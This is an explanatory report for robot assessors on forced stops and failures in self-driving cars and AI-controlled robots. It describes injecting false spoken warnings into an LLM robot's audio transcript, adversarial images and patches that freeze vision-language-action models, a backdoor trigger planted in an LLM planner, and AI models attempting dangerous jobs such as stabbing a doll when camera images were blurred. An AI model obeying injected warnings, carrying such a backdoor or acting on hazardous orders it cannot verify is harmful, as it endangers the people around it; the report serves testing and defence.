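These results describe software from 2022 and earlier. The Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the newest at the time. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the next major version, Apollo 7.0. Their tool, which checks for collisions, vehicles that stop moving and failed missions, found 520 hazardous behaviors in 20,635 simulated tests. The researchers traced these behaviors to 15 causes and patched four, which fixed those problems without apparent side effects. Because the total includes collisions and the tool deliberately searched for hazardous situations, it does not measure how often Apollo stops needlessly in normal traffic. The results do show that a mature planner can still contain many faults.

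Perception errors can produce the same symptom. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated Apollo car that stopped for a nonexistent obstacle. To tell the two causes apart, an assessor should save the list of detected objects at each stop. If the list includes something that was not there, the fault lies in perception. If the list is accurate, the assessor should examine the planner.

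Semantic denial of service can also work through speech. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot controlled by a general-purpose AI model. The model received a picture of the room, a task and a transcript of audio from the robot's microphone. They added short false warnings to the transcript, such as a report of an overheating motor. When the model's instructions treated sound as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 67.6 percent of trials, averaged over four models.

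Telling the models to treat all sound as unreliable reduced this to 11.7 percent, but they then responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazards. Instead of stopping, one model mostly acknowledged the warning repeatedly, which also kept it from working. Steinberg and Gal tried seven sets of instructions, and none made the models reliably distinguish false warnings from real ones. They recommend checks outside the model, such as verifying the speaker's voice before the words reach it, but did not test any.

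### Cones that stopped robotaxis

Robotaxis on public roads have also stopped for everyday objects. In 2021 a Waymo taxi carrying a passenger tried to turn right onto a four-lane road in Arizona and stopped because cones closed off the right lane. According to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*, the car moved a few minutes later and blocked the whole road. Construction workers removed the cones, but the car still did not leave. When Waymo's roadside crew arrived, it drove away, stopped at more cones, and drove off again as the crew approached. The crew eventually disabled the automatic driving, and a person took the wheel.

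The delay lasted more than ten minutes, and remote help made it worse. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Vice that its remote team had "provided incorrect guidance". Wan and colleagues suspected the planner because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but Waymo published no report on the cause.

Two years later, protesters in San Francisco used cones on purpose. Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to a plan to let Waymo and its competitor Cruise expand their robotaxi services, announced a "Week of Cone" in July 2023, shortly before a scheduled vote by the state regulator. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a video in which the group showed viewers how to place a cone on the hood of an empty car. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports dozens of such incidents over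 a few months. The cars flashed their orange lights and stayed put until someone removed the cone.

A reporter from Mission Local (2023) followed the group one night and watched it stop a Waymo and a Cruise car in the middle of the same street, and later another Cruise car. On its most successful night that week, the group stopped about ten cars. Its members said company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes. They tried to avoid cars with passengers, but at least once they approached an occupied car because they could not see through its dark windows.

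Neither company explained why a cone had this effect or answered KQED's questions about it. Waymo told Mission Local that the protesters misunderstood its vehicles, and called the protest vandalism. The protesters theorized that the cars treated the cones as a sign of an emergency. A cone on the hood might also block a sensor, or the software might stop the car for any object that close. Wan told KQED that programmers make such cars overly conservative, but his research had used open-source software, not either company's code.

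The protest is therefore weaker evidence of semantic denial of service than its fame suggests. Under the invariants of Wan and colleagues, stopping would not count as a fault, because an object on the hood is not off the road, and a car that drove off with a loose cone could drop it in front of a cyclist. An operator could narrow down the cause by repeating the test with a plain box of the same size, and then with a cone standing beside the lane. If the box also stops the car, the cone's meaning is probably not the cause.

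Cruise told Taylor that the protest had little effect on its fleet, which is plausible. According to KQED, the two companies ran about 400 cars in the city at night. If ten of them had stood still for half an hour each, the combined fleet would have lost about 1 percent of one hour's driving. People stuck behind those cars would also have lost time, which this figure does not include.

People can also stop a car by standing in front of it. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who did this to a robotaxi while they harassed its passenger. The car correctly stayed stopped rather than drive into them, and no change to the planner's margins would have helped her. She needed a remote operator who could talk to the men or call the police.

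### Why developers accept needless stops

Developers accept needless stops because a crash is so much worse. If one crash is as bad as 10,000 needless stops, to use an illustrative ratio, a less cautious setting that saved a fleet 1,000 stops a month would break even at one extra crash every ten months. With more crashes than that, the operator would be worse off, but a short trial could easily miss this because the cars would appear to run more smoothly in most weeks.

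The average harm from a stop can be misleading, though, because an attacker can choose where it happens. Wan and colleagues give as examples a highway exit ramp, where a sudden stop could cause a collision, and the street in front of a fire station. San Francisco's police and fire departments told KQED in 2023 that self-driving cars had interfered with rescue operations 55 times in six months. Some had blocked firehouse driveways or failed to move for emergency crews, while others had driven through emergency tape or over fire hoses. Making all the cars less likely to stop might have reduced the blockages, but it could also have caused more cars to drive over hoses.

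### When a planner keeps going

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 show what can happen when a planner gives too little weight to a reason for stopping. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains how this rule made cars drive past school buses. A car would stop correctly for a school bus with flashing red lights, then calculate that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and move off while the lights were still flashing.

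The rule was not new, but the fault appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions, and updated 3,067 vehicles in November. The new software no longer puts keeping out of the way ahead of waiting for a school bus. This gives assessors a reason to repeat planner tests after every update, including updates to other parts of the software.

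In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps in April. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

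The recall shows the risk of making a planner less cautious. If the software gives less weight to cones so that a prank cannot stop the car, it may also give less weight to cones that protect a road crew. The recall report includes no statement that Waymo had made the cars less cautious to prevent needless stops, so the recall cannot be attributed to a fix for the cone problem.

Waymo's remedy also reduced availability. The company restricted freeway driving after the May incidents and began to resume it on June 25, more than five weeks later. Its updated software recognizes construction zones better, ranks them higher among competing hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that has entered a zone. Slowing down is useful because it gives the sensors more time to determine whether the car is in a zone, without immediately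 stopping it on a freeway.

Slowing down is not always enough. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled about 3,800 robotaxis after an empty one drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, the cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross.

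### Testing both mistakes together

If a test counts only needless stops, a planner can score well by ignoring objects. The test should therefore pair each harmless scene with a similar-looking one that requires a stop, and the planner should have to handle both correctly. An operator can stage these pairs in a simulator or on a closed course with foam objects and dummies.

| Scene | The robot should continue | The robot should stop or wait |
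|---|---|---|
| Boxes beside a narrow lane | The boxes are off the road and the robot fits between them | A box leaves too little room |
| Stop sign | Someone has parked a bicycle off the road | A cyclist has arrived first and is waiting to cross |
| Crosswalk | A pedestrian is walking away | A pedestrian is stepping off the curb |
| Lane change | A car is following in the same lane | A car is alongside in the next lane |
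| Cones | The cones close a neighboring lane | The cones close the robot's own lane |
| Spoken warning | A loudspeaker plays a false alarm while the area is clear | A worker shouts because someone is in the robot's path |

In scenes where the robot should continue, the tester can move the objects closer in small steps to find the smallest interference that stops it. The tester measures recovery time from the moment the objects are removed.

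The two columns need very different numbers of runs. If a robot passes a scene 20 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for needless stops beside a cardboard box, but not for driving into a closed lane. Showing that the robot drives into a closed lane in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Most of those runs have to take place in simulation, with enough trials on the closed course to check that the real robot behaves the same way.

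## Testing robots driven by learned models

When a rule-based planner stops for no good reason, an engineer can check its list of detected objects and find the rule that made it stop, such as Apollo's safety buffer. Many newer robots have no such list or rules. They run on a vision-language-action model, a single learned model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. An assessor therefore has to test these robots mostly by changing the inputs and recording the resulting movements.

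### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a carrot in a bowl. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Speech recognition software turns the words into text. A visual encoder, which is a neural network trained on large numbers of pictures, turns the camera image into lists of numbers, each describing one small area of the image. A language model takes in these lists and the text. Like the models behind chatbots, it produces one token after another, but its tokens stand for movements instead of words or parts of words. An action decoder converts the tokens into motor commands, the arm moves a little, and the camera takes the next picture.

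OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, outputs seven tokens for each small movement. Three set the change in the hand's position, three set the change in its rotation, and one opens or closes the gripper.

A robot must also be able to stay still, for example when it has finished. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenVLA has a special "do nothing" token for this. Two other open models, SpatialVLA and π0, send movements in batches and finish each batch with an end token. If the end token comes first, the batch is empty and the arm stays where it is.

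At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The probability of the token for stopping is normally low in the middle of a task, but an attacker who raises it above the others freezes the robot.

### Images that freeze the arm

Wang and colleagues searched for adversarial examples that would freeze a robot whatever its user asked for. They assumed an attacker who knows the model completely but cannot see or change the instruction. The attacker's goal can be written as

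min over *x*′ of max over *p* of *L*(*F*(*x*′, *p*), freeze), with |*x*′ − *x*| ≤ 4/255 for every pixel.

Here *x* is the original picture, *x*′ the altered one, *p* the instruction and *F* the model. The loss *L* is small when the model is likely to output the stopping token. The inner part looks for the wording that makes freezing hardest, and the outer part alters the picture until even that wording fails to move the arm. The researchers added up the losses for 20 instructions and worked on them all at once. To find harder wordings, their program swapped words for synonyms, so "scale" became "weighing machine" and eventually "see cable car", a phrase no user would say.

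The limit of 4/255 keeps the change hard to see. A digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, and each number can change by at most 4, so a value of 120 could become anything from 116 to 124.

The tests used LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Each figure is the percentage of altered images that froze the model, averaged over four groups of tasks.

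| Change to the image | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Optimized for one instruction | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| Optimized for 20 varied instructions | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| Full FreezeVLA method | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

Random noise within the same limit hardly ever froze the models, so the freezes came from the optimization rather than from the disturbance itself. Most of the gain came from using many instructions. Searching for difficult wordings added only two or three percentage points on two models and about eleven on π0. OpenVLA's 8.3 percent may include freezes that would have happened anyway, since a model can output "do nothing" for an unaltered picture. An assessor repeating the test should include unaltered pictures as a second control.

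On SpatialVLA, changes limited to 1/255 caused almost no freezes, while changes of up to 8/255 caused them more than 95 percent of the time on average.

These results are the clearest forced stops in research on learned robot models, but they come from a white-box test with digitally altered images and no real robot. Nobody can shift every pixel by an exact amount with a sticker or a lamp. The attacker would have to alter the images between the camera and the model, and someone with that much access could usually halt the robot in a simpler way. The white-box assumption is more plausible here than for a robotaxi, because anyone can download these three models. But a company that has trained its own version further would have a somewhat different model, to which the published success rates do not apply.

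Wang and colleagues also point out that freezing is stable, because a camera mounted on a still arm keeps the same view. If an altered image instead makes the arm swing the wrong way, the view soon changes and the alteration may stop working.

### A patch designed without the whole model

A printed patch is closer to what a stranger could use. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed patches using only a model's encoders. They needed neither the language model behind the encoders nor any knowledge of the robot. Developers reuse encoders, and Li and colleagues warn that a weakness in a common one, such as CLIP or SigLIP, carries over to every system built on it.

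The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 5 percent of the area. Xu and colleagues optimized it to make the encoder's representation of the scene as different as possible from the one without the patch, and to disrupt the match between the image and the words of the instruction.

They then ran each model through 40 simulated tasks, 50 times each, and repeated the whole series three times. OpenVLA failed 25 percent of its tasks without a patch, 47 percent with a patch of random noise, and all of them with the optimized patch. For OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that also uses a camera on the arm's wrist, the figures were 3, 14 and 65 percent. For π0 they were 15, 19 and 46 percent. Unlike the faint noise in the freezing test, the random patch nearly doubled OpenVLA's failure rate, so part of the optimized patch's effect came from simply having something odd in view.

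Xu and colleagues describe the failures as repeated incorrect movements. However, they counted any task the arm did not finish within a set number of steps as a failure, so an arm that stood still would also have counted.

All the optimized patches looked a bit like a robot arm. The researchers suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because the training pictures nearly always show it. They also suspect that π0 did better because its training included wrist cameras from the start.

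One defense was to train OpenVLA's encoder to encode a scene the same way with and without a patch. The average failure rate under the study's own patch fell from 100 to 66 percent, while the failure rate without a patch rose by less than two percentage points. On the longest tasks, the arm still failed 91 percent of the time.

The earlier experiments were all simulated. *PASA-KV* (2026) tested a real arm from the company AgileX, controlled by a newer kind of model that also predicts how the scene will change. The patch was still digital and altered only the head camera's picture. With the more effective of two patches, the arm failed all 30 attempts at three tasks it could otherwise do at least some of the time, even though a second camera, on its wrist, was untouched. The results do not show how often the arm stood still and how often it moved wrongly.

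### Lasers, radio noise and ultrasound

Lu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can only send physical signals at the robot's cameras and microphone. They took eight methods from earlier research. A laser can blind a camera or, if it flickers, add colored stripes to the picture. A projector can throw a false pattern into the scene. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the picture between the camera and the computer, leaving false colors or missing sections. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor that some cameras use for stabilization, making them blur a steady picture. Ultrasound can also drown out a microphone, and either ultrasound or a laser can feed it a false instruction that people nearby do not hear.

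The team built digital versions of these effects and tested four models in simulation. They then tried the interference on a real Franka arm trained to pick up blocks, with ten attempts per model and method. The simulated figures for the two models below are the share of tasks completed at the strongest camera setting, averaged over the four LIBERO groups.

| Interference | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | π0, simulated | π0, real arm |
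|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 of 10 | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 48% | 0 of 10 | 53% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected pattern | 93% | 1 of 10 | 91% | 1 of 10 |
| Laser color stripes | 83% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 3 of 10 |
| False colors from electromagnetic noise | 96% | 0 of 10 | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| Missing sections from electromagnetic noise | 66% | 0 of 10 | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 45% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 1 of 10 |
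| Microphone drowned out | 62% | 7 of 10 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| False spoken instruction | 2% | 0 of 10 | 78% | 9 of 10 |

The simulated and real results agree for the false instruction but not for several camera methods, although Lu and colleagues see strong agreement between the two sets of results. A projected pattern that barely affected either model in simulation made both fail nine times out of ten on the real arm. Ten attempts are few, but ten failures in a row are hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 26 percent. The models on the real arm had learned from only an hour of recorded movements, which may have made them more fragile. A good result in simulation is therefore not enough to clear a robot for use.

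Across all four models, the real arm completed 33 of 40 attempts without interference and 12 of 240 with one of the six kinds of camera interference. During interference, the researchers saw the arm let go of its object, hit something, grasp the wrong object, or move erratically. Some of these wrong actions could damage the robot.

The false spoken instruction comes closest to a forced stop, because it was an order to ignore the task and not move. OpenVLA-OFT, which is designed to give instructions more influence, nearly always failed its task after hearing the order, while π0 mostly carried on with its task. The researchers suggest that π0 may have memorized which movements go with which scene. If so, it might also carry on after a genuine order to stop, so an emergency stop should never depend on the model.

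Drowning out the microphone had the most effect when the models could not infer the task from the scene alone. Without the instruction, all four models completed about 10 percent of tasks or fewer in the LIBERO group where the same objects can serve several goals.

Lu and colleagues also added disturbed pictures to the training data, at a rate of 30 percent. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from almost zero to 44 percent under medium blur, and from 4 to 16 percent when sections of the picture were missing. Its success rate on clean pictures fell by about three percentage points. The training included the same six kinds of interference as the test, so the gain against an unfamiliar kind could be smaller.

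### A hidden word in the planner

Some robots use a language model only to plan. The model turns "serve an apple" into a list of steps, and other software carries them out. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) showed how to hide a trigger in such a planner, a word that makes it output a plan the attacker chose in advance.

Companies often leave a general language model unchanged on a server and train a small add-on that adapts it to their robots. The team, from Binghamton University in New York State, put the trigger in the add-on by pairing nonsense words such as "herical" with a harmful plan in a tenth of the training examples. An attacker would have to supply training data or get into the training process, which a supplier could do but a passer-by could not.

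Researchers tested seven language models with two trigger words each. The trigger produced the complete harmful plan at least 97.3 percent of the time. Without it, the models' output was correct at least 99.4 percent of the time, and success at six ordinary household tasks in a simulator stayed about the same on average. An acceptance test using ordinary tasks would therefore have missed the harmful behavior. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, an instruction to serve an apple, followed by the trigger, led to a plan that ended with cutting a toy hand with a toy knife.

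That is a wrong action, but the attacker chooses what the trigger does and could just as well pair it with doing nothing.

Finding a trigger word by exhaustive search is not feasible. Each trigger consists of two tokens, and the smallest of the seven models has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which makes 2.5 billion pairs. Trying one pair a second would take about 80 years. Al Nahian and colleagues also note that existing detection methods are designed to find one dominant trigger, so an attacker who uses many trigger words is harder to catch. They planted up to 20 trigger words, and the weakest still worked 98 percent of the time. The practical protection is to know the source of every add-on and every set of training data, and to retrain from checked data when the source is in doubt.

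### A safety judge that also stops harmless work

Several of the same researchers have proposed a defense that does not depend on finding the trigger. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge the robot's plan. It first removes objects irrelevant to the task from the description of the room. The judge then checks each step in turn, using a record of what earlier steps have changed. This should help with plans whose steps look harmless on their own, such as pouring bleach into a cup, carrying the cup to a table and later using it to serve coffee. If the judge finds a step harmful, the robot halts and, in practice, makes a new plan.

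The team tested six judges on household plans, some with harmful steps that the researchers had inserted. Recall is the share of harmful plans that a judge catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are justified. When the judges looked at a whole plan at once, precision was at least 90 percent, but recall ranged from 51 to 96 percent. Checking step by step helped the three judges with low recall but mainly produced false alarms for the other three. Precision fell from 90 to 81 percent for GPT-4o-mini, from 96 to 75 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and from 93 to 69 percent for Grok-3-mini, with no real gain in recall.

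The judges raised false alarms over ordinary actions: when the robot walked toward a trash can, turned on a light after switching off another, or threw away clean towels. With each false alarm, the defense itself stops the robot, so someone who knows which actions trigger the judge could cause a stop with a harmless request.

In daily use, a much larger share of halts would be needless than in this dataset, because harmful plans are rare. Suppose a judge catches 95 percent of harmful plans and wrongly halts 5 percent of harmless ones. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the judge will halt about 500 harmless plans for each harmful one it catches. A robot that does 40 jobs a day would stop needlessly about twice a day. That may be acceptable if the robot makes a new plan within seconds, but it is hardly acceptable if a person has to come. An operator can measure the rate of needless halts before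 installing a judge by running it on a few weeks of saved plans.

### Robots that kept going when they should have stopped

In a test called RoboSpoof, published in November 2026, blurring a robot's camera made the robot less careful. The test comes from Robocurve, a company that, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, measures how well AI models and robots do real-world tasks. The Russian news article *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test's design and results.

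Five recent general-purpose models took turns controlling a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The models were Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. After each movement, the model received new pictures and chose the next movement. The researchers gave each model five dangerous jobs, such as stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, or pouring someone a drink from a bottle labeled as bleach. The right response was always to refuse. The bottles were empty and nothing was electrically live.

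With clear pictures, the models attempted the dangerous job in 81 of 300 trials, or 27 percent. When the researchers blurred every picture, the number rose to 263, or 88 percent. Blurring was nearly as effective as a tailored deception, in which the researchers replaced the dangerous object in the picture with a harmless one, for example an apple in place of the doll, and the models went ahead in 291 trials, or 97 percent.

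Gemini 4 Argon handled blurred pictures best, attempting the job in only 45 percent of trials, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the other four models. When the pictures were false, it still attempted 85 percent of the jobs.

These percentages count attempted wrong actions. A separate AI model did the scoring, and nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the figures are not accident rates. The models' refusals when the pictures were clear show that they could recognize most of the dangers. When the pictures were blurred, they lacked the information to do so but acted anyway.

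Antipov reports that the researchers want safeguards that stop a robot when it has too little information, even if the user insists. This is sound advice for a robot holding a knife, but it also means that a smear on the lens, which these models would have worked through, is enough to stop the robot. The safeguards therefore need different limits for different tasks. A robot could keep carrying towels with a blurred camera, but refuse to pour a liquid or pick up a blade until it can see clearly.

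### Whether larger models are sturdier

So far there is little sign that a larger model protects a robot better. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and π0 about 3.3 billion, yet OpenVLA did worse against the freezing images, the patches and nearly all the simulated camera interference. The hidden triggers worked on every model the Binghamton team tried, from less than one billion parameters to eight billion. Among the safety judges, the small GPT-4o-mini caught 94 percent of harmful plans, while Mixtral-8x22B, one of the largest open models in the test, caught 53 percent. Altaweel and colleagues think that safety training and step-by-step reasoning matter more than scale, though they could not check how the companies had trained the models. RoboSpoof used some of the most capable models available, and four of the five hardly ever refused once the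 pictures were blurred.

None of these studies changed only a model's size, so they cannot rule out a benefit from size, but a buyer should not count on one. The evidence for extra cameras is better. OpenVLA-OFT, which builds on OpenVLA but adds a wrist camera and the arm's own joint readings, withstood patches and camera interference much better in simulation. On the real arm, it did no better than OpenVLA once someone interfered with the cameras.

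### Telling a frozen robot from an idle one

A robot frozen by its own model gives few outward signs of trouble. Its motors hold their position, it has not hit anything, and no sensor reports a fault. Wang and colleagues warn that people and monitoring software can mistake this state for standby or a finished task. The usual safeguards also may not react. For example, the Egyptian delivery robot described earlier cuts its motors when valid commands stop arriving, but a model that outputs "do nothing" may keep sending valid commands with a speed of zero.

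A delay in noticing a freeze can disrupt work more than the freeze itself. Suppose an arm needs 12 seconds to pick an item, and a worker walks past every half hour. A freeze will go unnoticed for 15 minutes on average, which is 75 missed picks. An alarm that goes off after 36 seconds without a completed pick would limit the loss to about three picks, plus those missed while the arm is restarted.

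The alarm should go off when an open job stops advancing. An alarm based on movement would miss an arm that twitches without getting anywhere, and it would go off falsely when an arm stands still because it has no work. The software therefore has to check whether an instruction is still open, and it needs evidence from outside the model that the work is advancing, such as readings from a scale under the bowl or a light barrier on the conveyor belt. If the model reports whether it has finished, the same altered image could corrupt that report too.

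### Running the tests

Assessors can do most of this testing in software, without a laser or loudspeaker. A small program between the camera and the model can alter the pictures, much as an assessor can alter GNSS coordinates before they reach the localization software. Because the robot took a wrong action in most of the published failures, the first runs should be done in a simulator, and the next ones on a robot arm with blunt tools, soft objects and nobody within reach.

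The assessor first runs the robot on unaltered camera images to measure how often it fails or freezes without interference. The assessor then tests blur, random noise and a plain patch covering 5 percent of the view, each at increasing strength, first on one camera and then on all of them. The assessor also tests how the robot responds to different wordings of the instruction, to silence, and to a recorded voice telling it not to move.

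Every run needs a log of the model's outputs and the joint positions. The assessor can count a forced stop when no joint has moved for, say, ten seconds while an instruction is unfinished, and record other failures as wrong actions. The log shows whether the model output its stopping token or another program halted the arm.

An operator who has the model's files can ask a specialist laboratory to search a copy of the model for images that make the robot freeze, using pictures saved from normal work. The robot does not have to move during this test. The laboratory should also report results for random noise of the same strength, since only the difference between the two shows what optimization adds. An operator who rents the model over the internet usually cannot arrange this test and should ask the supplier for results.

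The same series should include scenes in which the robot has to stop. If the robot refuses to pour from a bottle marked as poison when the picture is clear, the assessor blurs the picture and gives the order again. Finally, the assessor restores the clean picture while the robot is frozen, times how long it takes to resume, and notes whether someone has to repeat the instruction first.

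## Testing the control software and its network links

Jamming, stickers and false signals change only the inputs to a robot's software. An intruder who gets into the robot's computer can change the software itself, switch off the checks that would catch a false reading, or send commands that the robot accepts as coming from its operator.

Changing a single setting can make a car stop unnecessarily. Apollo's default car, 2.11 meters wide with a 0.4-meter buffer on each side, stops for boxes at the edges of any lane narrower than 2.91 meters. If an intruder raised the buffer to 0.8 meters, the limit would rise to 2.11 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.71 meters, and the car would stop for boxes beside an ordinary 3.6-meter highway lane. The sensors and planner would all be working as designed, so an engineer would find the cause only by comparing the settings with a saved copy.

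An intruder can also disconnect the operator or trigger the emergency stop. Criminals could do this for money. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) cites an early demonstration, on industrial arms from Universal Robots, of ransomware, which locks a machine until its owner pays. Robots of the same model and software version usually share the same flaws, so one intruder may be able to stop many of them.

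An assessor should find out the least access an intruder needs to stop the robot's task through each part of the software, just as sensor tests measure the weakest or shortest interference that stops it. Opening the robot's case is the hardest form of access to get. Joining its local network or standing within Bluetooth range is easier, and an attack that needs only an internet connection can come from anywhere.

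### Wireless setup

A new robot has to join its owner's network before it can identify its owner, so it must briefly accept messages from a phone it has never connected to. Limiting setup to a few minutes after someone presses a button on the robot is safer than leaving it open permanently or protecting it with the same password on every machine.

GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269*, an entry in a public catalog of software flaws, reports that the warehouse robots MiR100 and MiR200 created their own Wi-Fi network with a widely known default name and password. The vendor had also printed both in past manuals. The operator could fix this by changing the password, but only after finding out that the network existed.

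The G1 EDU, a version of the G1 humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, had a more complicated weakness. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found two ways to take full control of the computer that runs the robot's movements. One began over Bluetooth, where the robot accepted the first setup messages without pairing. Later steps required a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether the account holder owned the robot.

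Anyone with full control of that computer could stop the robot and also operate its cameras and speakers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). A humanoid must constantly balance, so an intruder who shut down the wrong program could make it fall. Laflamme also warned that one hacked G1 could pass the attack to the next one in range, but he tested this on only two robots in one room.

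Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings on August 27. The check closed the easiest route, but a key someone already had could still be useful. On August 28, The Hacker News could not confirm that any version of the firmware, the software installed on the robot, fixed either flaw. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on September 1, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked this. An owner should install it and test whether an unknown phone can still start the setup.

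### The operator's app and the emergency stop

The clearest software route to a forced stop in 2026 was in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. On July 27 Spain's national cybersecurity agency published three flaws that affect version 5.5.0 of its controller app. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) rates all three as high severity:

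- The control system required no login. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its GPS and lidar, or trigger the emergency stop.
- The robot did not properly check who was joining a session. Someone with a modified app could join while the real operator was at work, without either the app or the robot alerting the operator.
- The messages between operator and robot had no cryptographic protection. An intruder on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

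An intruder has to join the Wi-Fi network first, so its password may be the only barrier. INCIBE reported no fix in July, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed none on December 4. Until there is a fix, an operator can set a long, unique Wi-Fi password and limit who knows it. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already described three other flaws in the same robot, one of them critical, so buyers have good reason to ask how the manufacturer tests its software.

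A robot should check who sent a stop command that arrives by radio, because the sender may be far away and unseen. A red button on the robot can work without a login, so that anyone who sees the robot about to hurt someone can halt it. Whoever presses the button has to be next to the robot, where other people can see them. For radio commands, the operator can log in at the start of the shift rather than in an emergency, and if the link fails, the robot's fail-safe response takes over.

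The assessor should also check what the emergency stop does. Cutting motor power to a legged robot while it is walking can make it fall. If the robot sits down before the motors switch off, a false stop delays its work but probably doesn't damage it.

### Messages inside the robot

A robot's perception, localization and planning usually run as separate programs that send one another messages. Many robots send these messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework. The original version of ROS does not check the identity of the programs exchanging them, because its developers expected every program on the network to be trustworthy.

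That expectation failed on the MiR robots. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* explains that the robots exposed their internal messages to every network connection, wired and wireless. Combined with the default Wi-Fi password, this could give an outsider control of the whole robot. The vendor's configuration caused the problem, and a better one could reduce it. The newer ROS 2 has tools to encrypt messages and verify their sender, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite later work that found weaknesses in those tools too.

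An intruder can disable a robot by delaying its messages, without necessarily having to forge any. The Egyptian delivery robot described earlier cuts its motors after 200 milliseconds without a valid command, so heavy traffic on its internal network could stop it. In the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on a staircase and fall, but considers delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds acceptable for ordinary handheld controllers. Delays are therefore probably most dangerous when they affect the messages that keep the robot balanced, rather than the operator's instructions about where to walk. Only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources involved direct tests of four-legged robots.

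An assessor can delay network messages in software, first by 10 milliseconds and then by more, and record the delay at which the robot stops or stumbles. A legged robot should hang from a safety frame during this test.

### Cloud accounts that reach other people's robots

A cloud service has to check who sent each command and whether that sender may control that particular robot. Several makers' services checked only the sender's identity, including Unitree's when it gave out keys and Shark's for its robot vacuums.

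Each connected Shark vacuum carried a digital certificate, a file that proved its identity to Amazon's servers. The certificates were genuine, but their permissions were too broad. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone holding one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same Amazon server region. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera feed, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

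The researcher then watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of them gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. This suggests how many vacuums someone might have reached, but he took control only of his own. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the permissions on its servers, so owners did not have to do anything. The researcher recorded the flaw as patched on July 20, 2026.

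Small companies have made similar mistakes. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an investigation by The Verge in which the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be Energize Lab's whole active fleet.

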